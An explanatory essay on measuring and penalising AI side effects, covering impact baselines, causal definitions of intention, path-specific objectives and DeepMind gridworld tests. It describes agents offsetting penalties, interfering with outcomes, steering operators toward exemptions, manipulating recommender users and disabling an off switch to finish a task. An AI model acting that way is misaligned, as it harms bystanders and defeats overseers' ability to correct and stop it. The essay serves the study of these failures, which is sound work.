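If half the builders in a town cut corners, a well-built house and a shoddy one get the same score, and if more than half do, the shoddy one scores better.

The designer should also fix this choice before the agent starts planning, because an agent free to change its own network could count any unwanted consequence as part of the goal. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), a proposal to insure AI agents action by action, includes a similar precaution. Each action incurs a charge for its extra risk compared with a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. A contract sets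 the defaults in advance, so that an operator who has seen the charge can't switch to a default that lowers it.

### Paint that keeps spreading

Yudkowsky gives a more alarming version of the collapsing house example, in which the AI paints the cars with self-replicating pink nanomachines. Once the cars are pink, their owners notice the colour and the nanomachines eat some bystanders. The paint causes both effects after the task is complete, so a rule that exempts everything downstream of a pink car exempts both.

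His tentative idea is to exempt only what most ways of doing the task would cause. Nearly every way of painting a car pink leads people to notice, but very few destroy the world. In terms of the table above, the comparison world becomes an average over all the ways of achieving the goal. If 99 ways in 100 use ordinary paint and the other uses nanomachines, the chance of runaway replication in the comparison world is 0.01. The ordinary plan then scores 0.01 on that variable and the nanomachine plan scores 0.99, as intended.

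The result depends on how one counts the ways of doing the task, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can yet do this rigorously. An AI that is very good at chemistry might know a few hundred ordinary pink paints and a million made of self-copying nanomachines. If every recipe counted equally, replication would be the normal consequence of painting a car. Weighting each recipe by how often human painters use it would rule out the nanomachines, but it would give no guidance for tasks that no human has done, such as curing cancer.

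He also has an objection that applies even if the counting works. If we tell an AI to shut down a nuclear power plant, we want it to err on the side of preventing a release of radioactivity, not to aim for a typical amount of damage. Suppose the chance of a leak averages 5 per cent across all the ways of shutting down the plant. A careful AI that reduces the chance to 0.1 per cent differs from the average by 4.9 percentage points, so it incurs the same penalty as a careless one that raises it to 9.9 per cent. The designer could count only changes for the worse, but then has to tell the agent what "worse" means.

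### Can the line do without human values?

Low impact appealed to researchers because it seemed to spare the designer from specifying which effects are bad. In Yudkowsky's example, we accept people noticing that their cancer is gone, but not a cure that multiplies and consumes the biosphere. If the agent needs to know this to tell the two apart, the designer is back to specifying what is bad. The size of the effects doesn't help much either, because a cure for cancer cuts hospital incomes and raises the world's population, and by most neutral measures those are larger changes than one leaking reactor. Yudkowsky thinks sorting such cases with a generic measure would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible.

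The causal line also fails in the opposite direction, by counting effects the operator would accept. Taylor and colleagues point out that spending money on materials isn't a follow-on effect of having a house, yet the operator will normally tolerate it. We can add a variable for whether the timber merchant's stock is still in the yard. The stock is there in the comparison world, where nobody bought anything, and gone under b and l. The scores become 1 for b, 0.99 for s and 1.8 for l, so counting one ordinary purchase makes stripping the neighbour's house the lowest-impact way to build.

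Weights on the variables would fix this example, but someone needs a way to choose them. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. One reaction releases a little toxic waste and another releases a lot of harmless oxygen. The toxic reaction incurs the smaller penalty, and no choice of μ helps, because a large μ only makes the AI shut the plant down. Armstrong adds that the right weights depend on the measure's purpose. People would accept one degree of warming on Venus in exchange for a cure for cancer, so a measure of side effects should nearly ignore it. For someone trying to contain a powerful AI, the same warming would be a disaster, because only an immensely powerful system could have caused it. Exempting the consequences of the task moves a measure towards the purpose of measuring side effects, which requires weights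 that reflect what people care about.

Yudkowsky considers the possibility that each task has only a few consequences worth exempting, so the agent would need only a few values. For a cancer cure, the exempt consequences might be that people notice they are healthy, that more of them are alive, and that they use more resources. The agent would then minimise all other consequences. This list is far shorter than a list of all possible harms, but omitting an entry can still be dangerous, because the agent then has a reason to prevent the benefit that the designer forgot.

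Christiano prefers to have the agent learn which changes to avoid by predicting whether a human, if asked, would call a given change problematic. An agent too limited to grasp which changes are important could still learn which are big, and treat every big change as having, say, a 1 per cent chance of being important. It would then learn a concept of impact as one input to its prediction, without anyone having to define it. Yudkowsky replied that such predictions may not generalize from the training examples to the new options available to a more capable system. He would trust the agent more if its programmers understood which concept it had learned.

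### Asking about the largest effects

If the line between the task's own consequences and side effects depends on values, an impact measure may still help decide what to ask the operators. In Yudkowsky's fallback, the system sorts the effects of its plan by size and shows the largest to its operators before acting. The measure then only has to get every large effect onto the list, and the operators judge which ones are acceptable. Taylor and colleagues also recommend asking such questions, both to catch the unsound house and to approve the money for materials. Lindner and colleagues suggest asking the designer for feedback when the penalty is high.

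For this purpose, comparing with ∅ works better than comparing with a ready-made house. Under s, the operator would see the new house at 1, the loss of the neighbour's house at 0.99 and the family's home at 0.8, and would strike out the second. Under r, the collapse appears at 0.3 however the designer has drawn H, because nothing can collapse if the agent builds nothing. But a ranking by single variables would put the poison that kills one random resident in a town of 1,000 at the very bottom, as a thousand entries of 0.001 each.

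Operators can also review only a limited number of consequences. Yudkowsky supposes a team of ten, each able to do four detailed checks and forty quick ones a day without getting sloppy. That makes 440 checks a day, so a catastrophe that ranks thousandth on the list would go unchecked. He also expects any procedure strict enough to catch the disasters to raise a huge number of false alarms.

Some researchers have therefore tried to cut the number of questions. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) describe an agent that changes nothing without permission. Asking about every feature would be "unbearably tedious", so the agent considers only features that its best plan would change under some possible set of answers. In their example, a robot has to reach a switch and might dirty a carpet, move boxes or open a door on the way. It doesn't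 ask about a box that no good route touches. If the robot may ask only one question, it calculates the most by which each candidate could turn out worse than another question, and picks the candidate for which this amount is smallest.

In the house network, leaving fires aside, suppose the operator has cleared every change except selling the timber and pulling down the neighbour's house, and the task is worth 0.9 under b and 1 under s. If the agent asks about the timber, it loses 1 in the worst case, where only pulling down the neighbour's house was allowed, whereas asking about the neighbour's house loses at most 0.9. Under this rule, the agent therefore first asks whether it may pull down the neighbour's house, because the rule ignores how unlikely a yes is. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang et al., 2020) gives a later method for agents that don't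 yet have a plan they know to be safe. The agent asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

Asking many questions over a long period is itself a drawback. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) requires the number of questions to grow more slowly than the number of time steps, so that the agent asks less and less often, and judges separately how well the agent acts. Chen instead uses a budget. Each action has a charge, which measures the risk of losses, and a cautious estimate of that charge is deducted from the budget. If the estimate exceeds what is left, the system blocks the action, replaces it with the safe default or refers it to a human. The total risk stays within the budget if the estimates are high enough. But this method relies on someone having already decided which changes count as losses.

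An agent that has to ask permission may also try to influence the answer. Yudkowsky notes that a system with a procedure for exempting consequences may prefer operators who exempt more, and may look for consequences its operators are likely to exempt by mistake.

The list of effects also depends on the agent's predictions. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) observes that agents built on language models mostly lack a model that predicts an action's indirect effects before they take it. In one example, an agent changes a database exactly as the user asked but silently removes a rule that other services depend on. As a remedy, the paper studies a planner that simulates each action, discards those with a forbidden effect further downstream, and defers if none are left. Under an earlier specification of the planner's causal model, the learned graph had no arrows in any run, so an agent relying on it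 would have had no indirect effects to report to its operators.

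## Defining side effects by what the agent aims at

All the measures so far compare the actual world with an alternative, such as the world in which the agent does nothing. In everyday speech, though, a side effect is an effect that someone did not intend. *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs* (Ashton, 2022) argues that AI researchers should use the term as doctors do, for effects that are secondary to the intended one. Ashton complains that the field has left the term vague and is preoccupied with the safety of vases. Ashton also objects that labelling a harm a "side effect" tacitly lowers responsibility for it. On Ashton's view, identifying an algorithm's side effects requires knowing its purpose and the causal mechanisms involved.

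The procedure has three main steps:

1. List the intended outcomes of the policy.
2. Add every intermediate outcome that is necessary for them.
3. Everything else that causally depends on the policy is a side effect.

The second step comes from the principle in law and philosophy that anyone who intends an end also intends the necessary means. Ashton calls this the omelette requirement, because a cook who intends to make an omelette also intends to break the eggs. It matters for machine learning because designers often specify an objective and let training determine how the agent achieves it. An intended outcome that fails to occur isn't a side effect either, and Ashton tentatively suggests calling such cases "adverse outcomes".

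If the agent's purpose in the house network is that the new house exists, then under b the family's new home is a side effect, though a welcome one. So is the changed weather, and the list of side effects soon grows as long as the list of affected variables. Ashton then sorts the harms by culpability, using the levels of the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law. A harm can be the actor's purpose, a result the actor knew was almost certain, a risk the actor foresaw and took anyway (recklessness), or a risk a reasonable person would have foreseen (negligence). An agent that leaves out the bracing, knowing this gives the house a 30 per cent chance of collapse, is reckless. The changed weather fits none of these levels, because nobody could have foreseen which way it would change.

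Plan s is harder to classify. The network has no arrow from N to H, so the loss of the neighbour's house counts as a side effect. But under s the timber for the new house comes from the neighbour's, so the new house can go up only if the neighbour's comes down. A more faithful graph would therefore have an arrow from N to H. The loss would then be a necessary means, and so intended rather than a side effect.

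This is a serious problem for an impact penalty, though it is sensible as a legal verdict, since destroying a house on purpose is worse than destroying it by accident. Suppose a designer exempts intended outcomes and penalises the summed changes in probability of the rest. With the network as first drawn, b scores 0.8 and s scores 1.79. With the extra arrow, s also scores 0.8, because the agent destroyed the neighbour's house deliberately and that outcome is now exempt. A designer who uses this definition would also have to penalise harmful means, and would need a way to decide which means are harmful.

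### A formal definition of intention

Ashton's first step assumes that we can tell what an agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define this for an agent that maximises expected utility. Roughly, the agent intends to affect a variable if it would have had no reason to act had the variable been certain to turn out the same way regardless. More exactly, an agent that does a intends to affect the variables O if they belong to some set O′ for which

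E[u(a)] ≤ max over a′ in REF(a) of E[u(a′, with O′ as it would be under a)],

and no smaller part of O′ is enough. REF(a) is a reference set of alternative actions. The condition means that once O′ is guaranteed, some alternative is at least as good as a.

The definition includes the larger set O′ because an agent can have several reasons for acting. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still have a reason to plant it if only one of the deaths were guaranteed, but not if both were, so he intends both. Requiring the smallest such set excludes bystanders' deaths that gave him no reason to act.

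In the house example, suppose again that the building is worth 1 and bought timber costs 0.1, so s is worth 1, b is worth 0.9 and ∅ is worth 0. If ∅ is the only alternative, guaranteeing the new house makes ∅ worth 1, as much as s, so the agent intends the house. Guaranteeing only the loss of the neighbour's house leaves ∅ at 0, so the agent doesn't intend that loss. If b is the only alternative, guaranteeing the new house changes nothing, because b already provides one. Guaranteeing that the agent keeps its money does make b as good as s.

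Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a similar case in which a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only intends to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. So a definition based on intention still needs something like a baseline.

Whether an effect counts as a side effect also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose we draw the arrow from N to H and add an alternative k, in which the agent builds only with timber already lying loose next door. Normally k works only if the neighbour's house has come down by itself, so it is worth 0.01. If we guarantee that the house is down, k is worth 1, as much as s, so the agent intends the destruction. But a modeller could use separate variables for the loose beams and the lost home. Only the beams help with building, so guaranteeing the lost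 home alone leaves k at 0.01. The agent then intends to take the beams, and the loss of the home is a side effect again.

The same thing happens in a variant of the trolley problem. Someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man stops it before it reaches five others. If the model has one variable for hitting the man and another for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death. If the death itself stops the trolley in the model, the person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this and suggest that the second model suits someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

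Criminal law avoids this loophole through oblique intent, which covers side effects that are natural consequences of an act even though they were not its aim. Ashton (2021) discusses an owner who bombs their own plane to collect the insurance. Two counterfactual accounts of intent fail to show that the owner directly intended to murder the people on board, since their deaths contribute nothing to the payout. Oblique intent covers those deaths, and it would also cover the loss of the neighbour's home under s, however one models the beams. It is less clear whether it applies when the agent raises the risk of collapse by four percentage points in each of 1,000 houses, because it is almost certain that some family will lose its home, but not that any particular family will.

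### Intending an outcome in some cases only

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the result. A surgeon who operates on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends to bring about a particular outcome only if that outcome is the best of those the agent thinks possible.

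Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, show that this addition can give strange results. In their example, a recommendation algorithm scores well when a user keeps watching, and best when the user falls asleep with the app on. The algorithm can't influence whether the user falls asleep. Under the older definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep.

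In their own definition, Ward and colleagues consider each possible setting of the noise terms separately, and guarantee an outcome only in the settings where this is needed to make an alternative as good as the decision the agent chose. Suppose the agent's goal is to house the family, and it chooses b. In 10 per cent of cases the family would have found a home anyway, and in another 10 per cent it finds none even with the new house. The agent intentionally causes the family to have a home only in the remaining 80 per cent. Ward and colleagues prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world, so an effect the agent could not foresee is never intentional.

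### Incentives in a causal diagram

Intention concerns the reasons behind one agent's choice, but a designer may also want to know in advance which variables any agent with a given objective would have reason to control. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with decision nodes, which the agent sets, and utility nodes, whose expected sum the agent maximises. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent can observe before choosing. In the house example, A becomes a decision node, and we add a utility node U with an arrow from H. If timber costs money, U also needs an arrow from a node for the money spent.

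Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X. It exists if, for every optimal policy π*,

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U],

where d is some alternative decision and everything apart from X still responds to π*. In words, the agent's influence on X makes a difference to its utility. Suppose s is the only optimal policy. If we replace H by its value under ∅, the house disappears and the utility falls from 1 to 0, so the agent has an incentive to control H. Replacing N by its value under ∅ changes nothing unless the diagram has an arrow from N to H. With that arrow, the neighbour's house would usually still be standing, and the utility would fall to 0.01.

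Everitt and colleagues prove that the graph is often enough to tell whether a control incentive exists. A control incentive on X is possible only if a path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, and whenever such a path exists, some choice of numbers in the model produces the incentive. The same criterion applies to Ward and colleagues' definition of intention.

Control incentives exclude mere side effects by design. Carey's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds impact incentives to cover them. An impact incentive on X exists if every optimal policy moves X, on average, more than a chosen distance from its value under a baseline policy. The graph allows an impact incentive on X whenever X and some utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if X has no influence on utility.

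| Variable | Control incentive possible | Control incentive possible, with an arrow from N to H | Impact incentive possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| H (new house) | yes | yes | yes |
| N (neighbour's house) | no | yes | yes |
| F (family housed) | no | no | yes |
| W (weather) | no | no | yes |

The last column has the same fault as counting affected variables, because the graph alone rules nothing out. The actual impact incentive depends on the numbers and on the phrase "every optimal policy". If bought timber is free, b and s are equally good. The agent then has no incentive of either kind on N, because b is optimal and leaves the neighbour's house alone. But the agent may still choose s, so the lack of an incentive doesn't guarantee that the house is safe.

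The diagrams also help explain the stasis incentives that Arbital warns of. Carey points out that penalising changes in X gives X a path to the agent's utility, and so creates a control incentive that may not have existed before. The designer may want this incentive. For example, if outside political groups post extremist videos, a recommender with an incentive to keep users' opinions stable would suppress the videos. But if the designer is worried that the recommender itself will manipulate users, Carey thinks it is better for it to have no incentive to control their opinions, so that people can still change their minds for other reasons.

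### Ignoring one channel of influence

One way to get rid of a control incentive is to cut the path that creates it, at least in the agent's calculations. Jessica Taylor, the lead author of the research agenda with the house example, formalised an early version that she credits to the researcher Chris Olah. In Taylor (2016), *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, the agent chooses A to get a good outcome C but ignores its influence through B. For example, C might be the agent's reward and B the program that calculates it. For two probability distributions over actions, d and d′, let

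v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

B responds to an action drawn from d, while everything else responds to a separate action drawn from d′. The agent should choose d so that, given the B that d produces, no d′ does better than d itself.

Taylor's example has four actions: shut down, press the shutdown button and then shut down, make ten paperclips (after which humans press the button), or destroy the button and make nine. If nobody presses the button, utility is the number of paperclips. If someone does, utility is 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button and then shutting down, and 0 for the others. No single action satisfies the condition. If the agent shuts down, nobody presses the button, and with the button unpressed, making ten paperclips would have given higher utility. If it makes ten paperclips, humans press the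 button, and with the button pressed, shutting down would have given higher utility.

The solution is to choose between these two actions with a fair coin toss, so the button has a one-half chance of being pressed. The agent then calculates that each action is worth 5, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it. So the agent leaves the button alone, as intended. But its real utility is 0 whichever action the coin selects, because the agent calculates as if the button were unrelated to its action.

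A commenter on the post found that the agent also ignores useful evidence. Suppose the agent can see a coin toss that determines whether the button gets pressed, and the best action depends on the button. The agent disregards the coin because v_d draws B without conditioning on the coin. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a follow-up post, considers making B artificially independent of the action, which again requires some assumed distribution over actions.

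Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, replace the agent's own behaviour with a fixed default action ā. They call Z the delicate variables, which the agent should not use as a means to an end. Up to a constant that doesn't affect the choice, the agent maximises

V(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)],

where Z_ā is the value Z would have had under ā, given the same chance events. The agent thus evaluates each action as if it could not influence Z. Because the chance events stay the same, the agent in the coin example could use what it sees.

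The table applies this to the house, with N as the delicate variable and ∅ as the default.

| Action | Ordinary utility | Path-specific, with an arrow from N to H | Path-specific, without that arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ (nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b (bought timber) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| s (stripped timber) | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

With the arrow, the agent calculates as though the neighbour's house will almost certainly still be standing and provide no timber, so it buys some. Without the arrow, the agent destroys the house as before, because losing the house was never a means to anything in the model. The path-specific objective therefore removes the harm only when it is a means, not when it is a side effect.

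In Farquhar and colleagues' example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns a reward of 1 for going the long way and 10 for going the short way, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could barge them into the river. An ordinary agent does so. An agent whose objective fixes the person's position on the path sees no gain in barging and goes the long way, but it will take the short way if the person falls in for some other reason. A designer could also prevent the barging with a large enough penalty, but the method is for cases where nobody knows what to penalise, such as changes in people's political beliefs.

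### What happened to the recommender's users

Content recommendation is the standard application. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman (2021), *Counterfactual control incentives*, illustrates this with a system that plans five posts for a user who leaves at the first one they don't click. The user clicks each cat post with probability 0.5. They click a first panda post with probability 0.4, but it makes them so fond of pandas that they click every later panda post.

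Five cat posts get about 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so an ordinary system shows pandas. If the system calculates as though opinions can't change, it predicts only about 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it shows cats.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation where a population of small neural networks recommended ten types of article to ten types of user over 2,000 steps. The researchers assumed that users would become more interested in whatever they saw, and that those who clicked would come back more often. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst, which rewarded networks for making users more predictable. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the networks to make users return more often.

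They estimated the users' undisturbed preferences in three ways: by freezing them at their starting values, by simulating a recommender that chose at random, and by assuming that each user's preference for their favourite topic slowly grew stronger. Over 100 runs, all three reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Preferences still drifted, because even a random recommender caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more by repeatedly showing people what they already liked.

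The researchers could make these calculations because they had a simulator. In general, experiments can't identify path-specific effects over more than one time step without further assumptions, for the same reason that they can't identify other counterfactual outcomes.

### Damage without an incentive

The drift that remained reflects the main limit of this approach, which is that an agent with no incentive to control a variable may still damage it while pursuing something else. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable stable if actions that don't aim at it are unlikely to harm it. Their analogy is a puzzle box, which opens if you press exactly the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions, but a neighbour's house in the path of a bulldozer is not. They add that several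 earlier methods also relied on stability as an unacknowledged assumption. They also note that one can hardly prove a system stable, though a single example is enough to prove it unstable.

Armstrong and Gorman argue that the incentive may remain. In their example, a mobile game matches new players with stronger opponents who carry expensive weapons, so that the new players lose and buy the same weapon. The designers tell the AI to predict purchases as though each player's ranking of the weapons had not changed. This works if players are choosing between an ordinary sword and a flashy one that is no better, because seeing the flashy sword changes only the ranking.

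It can fail if the flashy weapon is a mace. Players who lose to a mace also start learning to use one, so the AI sees players with a new ranking and mace skills, or with the old ranking and sword skills. It never sees the old ranking combined with mace skills, which is the case it has to predict. Its data fit two models equally well, one in which rankings determine purchases and one in which skills do. If the AI learned the second model, inserting the old ranking makes no difference and it keeps pushing the mace. A few unusual players might supply the missing combination, such as an artist who ignores the weapons' power but likes the look of the mace, but the AI would then treat everyone according to what the artist bought.

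In the comments, one of the researchers behind control incentives agreed that an agent may still influence a variable without such an incentive. They had added the word "instrumental" to the name partly to separate deliberate control from control as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the problem was worse, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Farquhar and colleagues leave these "incentivised side-effects" to future work. They mention that the content a user finds most interesting may also happen to radicalise them.

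Carey adds the difficulty, suggested by Christiano, that a system's incentives can depend on which part of it we count as the agent. Q-learning, for example, trains a system to estimate the future reward of each action and then pick the action with the highest estimate. If we model the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, it has an incentive to control its future surroundings. But it has no such incentive if we model only the part that picks the highest estimate, and its effect on those surroundings then counts as a side effect. The physical system is the same in both cases, and its influence may be just as finely tuned to the reward.

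### Inferring aims from behaviour

Engineers rarely know what causal model a trained system uses, if it uses one at all. Ward and colleagues therefore propose testing intention through behaviour, by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the system acts differently. Suppose a building robot flattens the neighbour's house. If it drives the same route when the house is already down, flattening it was probably not the aim. If it leaves the house standing when loose beams are available and collects those instead, its aim was to get the timber.

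They apply the test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game with a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of one agent, it carried on to the end of the level as before, so getting the coin wasn't its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course when the coin moved, so by the same test it intended to get the coin.

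Ward and colleagues also tried the test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, the model urged them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model intended to get the user medical attention. In another case, they told the model to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but carried on if the user said "apple".

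These are individual demonstrations, and one shows how easily the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues give two other explanations. The model may not have recognised that the instructions were for an explosive until the user named it, or the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to harmlessness relative to helpfulness. A prompt change that guarantees an outcome can also change what the system knows or pursues, and the test can't separate these effects.

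The test matches the definition based on the agent's own beliefs only if the agent would respond optimally to every intervention and would change its behaviour only for a strict gain. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to meeting these conditions for the test to be useful. But if agents built on such models mostly can't predict indirect effects, as *Outcome-Aware Agents* observes, they may cause a great deal of damage that they neither intend nor foresee. Under Ashton's scheme, that damage would count as negligence at most, however large it was.

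## Choosing the baseline as time passes

In the house network the agent acts only once, so doing nothing is a single intervention, do(A=∅). An agent that works for a year has an action node in every time slice. "The agent did nothing" could then mean that it never acted, or only that it skipped its latest action. With the same task and deviation measure, an agent may rescue a vase under one baseline and smash it under the other.

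### Three baselines on the unrolled network

Let Sₜ be all the variables of the world at time t, and Aₜ the agent's action at that time. Arrows run from Sₜ and Aₜ to Sₜ₊₁. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind compare three baselines. The table shows each at time 3.

| Baseline | How the network reaches it | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
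| (Actual events) | s₀ –a₀→ s₁ –a₁→ s₂ –a₂→ s₃ | none |
| Starting state | s₀ | do(S₃=s₀) |
| Inaction from the start | s₀ –∅→ s₁′ –∅→ s₂′ –∅→ s₃′ | do(A₀=∅, A₁=∅, A₂=∅) |
| Stepwise inaction | s₀ –a₀→ s₁ –a₁→ s₂ –∅→ s₃′ | do(A₂=∅), starting from the actual s₂ |

The starting-state baseline intervenes on the state of the world. It cuts every arrow into S₃, including those that carry the effects of the weather and other people, so the agent is penalized for anything that has changed since it was switched on. The two inaction baselines intervene only on the agent's actions and leave the other influences on S₃ in place.

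### Sushi and a vase

Krakovna and colleagues use two small gridworlds, simulated boards of squares that an agent moves around, to show what goes wrong. In one, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent only has to get to a goal square, and it can do so just as quickly with or without knocking the dish off the belt. Because nobody has eaten the sushi at the start, a penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline gives the agent a reason to knock the dish off and keep the person from eating, which is an example of interference.

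The same thing happens in an unrolled house network if the neighbours decide to pull down their own house and build a bigger one. Their house was standing at the start, so its loss adds 1 to the agent's score at every later step, unless the agent stops the demolition.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) points out that the agent often couldn't preserve the starting state even if that were desirable, because the world changes irreversibly. A Future of Life Institute article describes a problem with tasks that require an irreversible step, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. If the penalty depends only on whether the agent can still return to the starting state, breaking the eggs incurs the full penalty, and further irreversible damage adds nothing to it.

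A baseline of inaction from the start removes the agent's reason to interfere, since the person also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing. But this baseline fails in the second gridworld, where the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so the agent keeps being penalized for the rescued vase. It can avoid further penalties by collecting the reward, then putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Krakovna, in an early account quoted in *Worrying about the Vase*, called this overcompensation; it is now usually called offsetting.

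Offsetting can greatly reduce the agent's total penalty over a long period. Suppose the agent gets a single reward of 1 for building the family's house, R is the sum of changes in probability, and the penalty applies at each of 20 steps. If the agent leaves the house standing, the penalty is 1.8μ per step, or 36μ in total. If it demolishes the house after one step and the family loses its home again, the total penalty is only 1.8μ.

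The stepwise baseline, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced, penalises each change once, when the agent makes it. Building the house incurs a penalty of 1.8. At the next step the comparison world already contains the house, so leaving it alone incurs no penalty and demolishing it incurs another 1.8. The baseline is also easy to calculate because it depends only on the previous state, whereas inaction from the start requires a record of how long the agent has been running.

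However, it doesn't solve the case of the locked-out family. Once the family has moved in, locking them out adds 0.8, so the agent leaves them alone. But an agent that fits the lock in the same step as it builds, as in option l, scores 1.0 instead of 1.8.

### Rolling both branches forward

If the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. It breaks two steps later, but it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. The stepwise baseline therefore never counts the breakage. It also misses the collapse of the unbraced house, because by the time the house collapses, it would do so even if the agent did nothing.

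The usual repair is an inaction rollout. From the actual state after the action, a model predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. It makes the same prediction from the baseline state, and the penalty compares the two futures. Turner and colleagues compared them at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over all later moments. For a deviation measure d that compares two states, the idea is

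R = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ d(sₜ₊ₖ, s′ₜ₊ₖ),

where k runs from 0 upwards, both sequences of states come from rollouts, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later moments less weight. If d is 1 when the vase has broken in one future only, and it breaks after two steps, the penalty is γ². With γ = 0.9 that is 0.81, and the agent incurs it when it puts the vase on the belt.

Lindner and colleagues note that an agent that jumps can't plan its landing, because the rollouts assume that it does nothing after leaving the ground. They suggest predicting the agent's future from the policy it actually follows. This would be more realistic, but the penalty for the current action would then depend on everything the agent plans to do later.

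### What the experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues reported their experiments in the 2019 revision of the paper. They trained agents by Q-learning for 10,000 episodes per run and averaged the results over 20 runs. They used a perfect model of the gridworld to calculate the outcomes of doing nothing. They combined each baseline with three deviation measures, all based on what the agent could still achieve from a given state. The table gives the results for one of these measures, relative reachability, in the version that gives less weight to states that take longer to reach. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means interference or offsetting.

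| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | near 1 | 0 | near 1 |

The agents without a penalty also did well, because each test checks for a harm that an agent has reason to cause only if its penalty is badly chosen. Some versions of the penalty did not produce the predicted fault. When the measure ignored every reversible change, taking the vase off the belt incurred no penalty, so the agent had nothing to offset. A penalty that depended only on whether the agent could return to the starting state did not make it interfere with the sushi. The agent could not return to that state whatever it did, so the penalty was the same for every action.

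For each penalty, the researchers tried eight strengths between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designer really wanted. A real-world designer has no such score. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes, because none of the eight strengths prevented them.

In another test, the agent could disable its off switch to finish its task. With the starting-state baseline, every penalty prevented this, probably because disabling the switch was irreversible. With the baseline of inaction from the start, penalties that counted only losses of ability did not prevent it, but those that also counted gains did. Krakovna and colleagues had no results for the stepwise baseline on this test.

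In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna was less enthusiastic about the vase test. In the first version, the agent kept putting the vase back on the belt and taking it off to earn the reward again. The designers stopped this by arranging the board so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back. Krakovna now thought the problem was largely that the agent was rewarded for rescuing the vase instead of for the vase being intact.

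### Tests since then

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, which Krakovna and other DeepMind researchers published in 2020, returned to inaction from the start as the baseline. It also formally defined interference. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy does better than the baseline policy of doing nothing when the task reward is removed and only the part of the reward concerned with side effects remains.

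In the new method, the agent earns a bonus for being able to complete other tasks afterwards. Without a baseline, this bonus rewards interference even in a world with only two states. Suppose the world moves by default from x₀ to x₁ and can't return, but the agent can hold it at x₀, from which both states remain reachable. If γ is 0.99, holding it there is worthwhile unless a future task that needs x₁ is at least a hundred times as likely as one that needs x₀. With a baseline, the agent earns no bonus for keeping open an option that would have closed anyway. The researchers prove that the baseline removes the incentive to interfere in any deterministic world.

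Tests of the method used the sushi belt and several worlds with vases and boxes. An exact version interfered with the sushi once per episode without the baseline and never with it. A version that used a neural network to estimate the bonus interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. In the worlds that tested for side effects, adding the baseline made no difference. These agents had no perfect model of inaction, so they learned its results from experience and assumed that nothing would change wherever they had not yet tried standing still.

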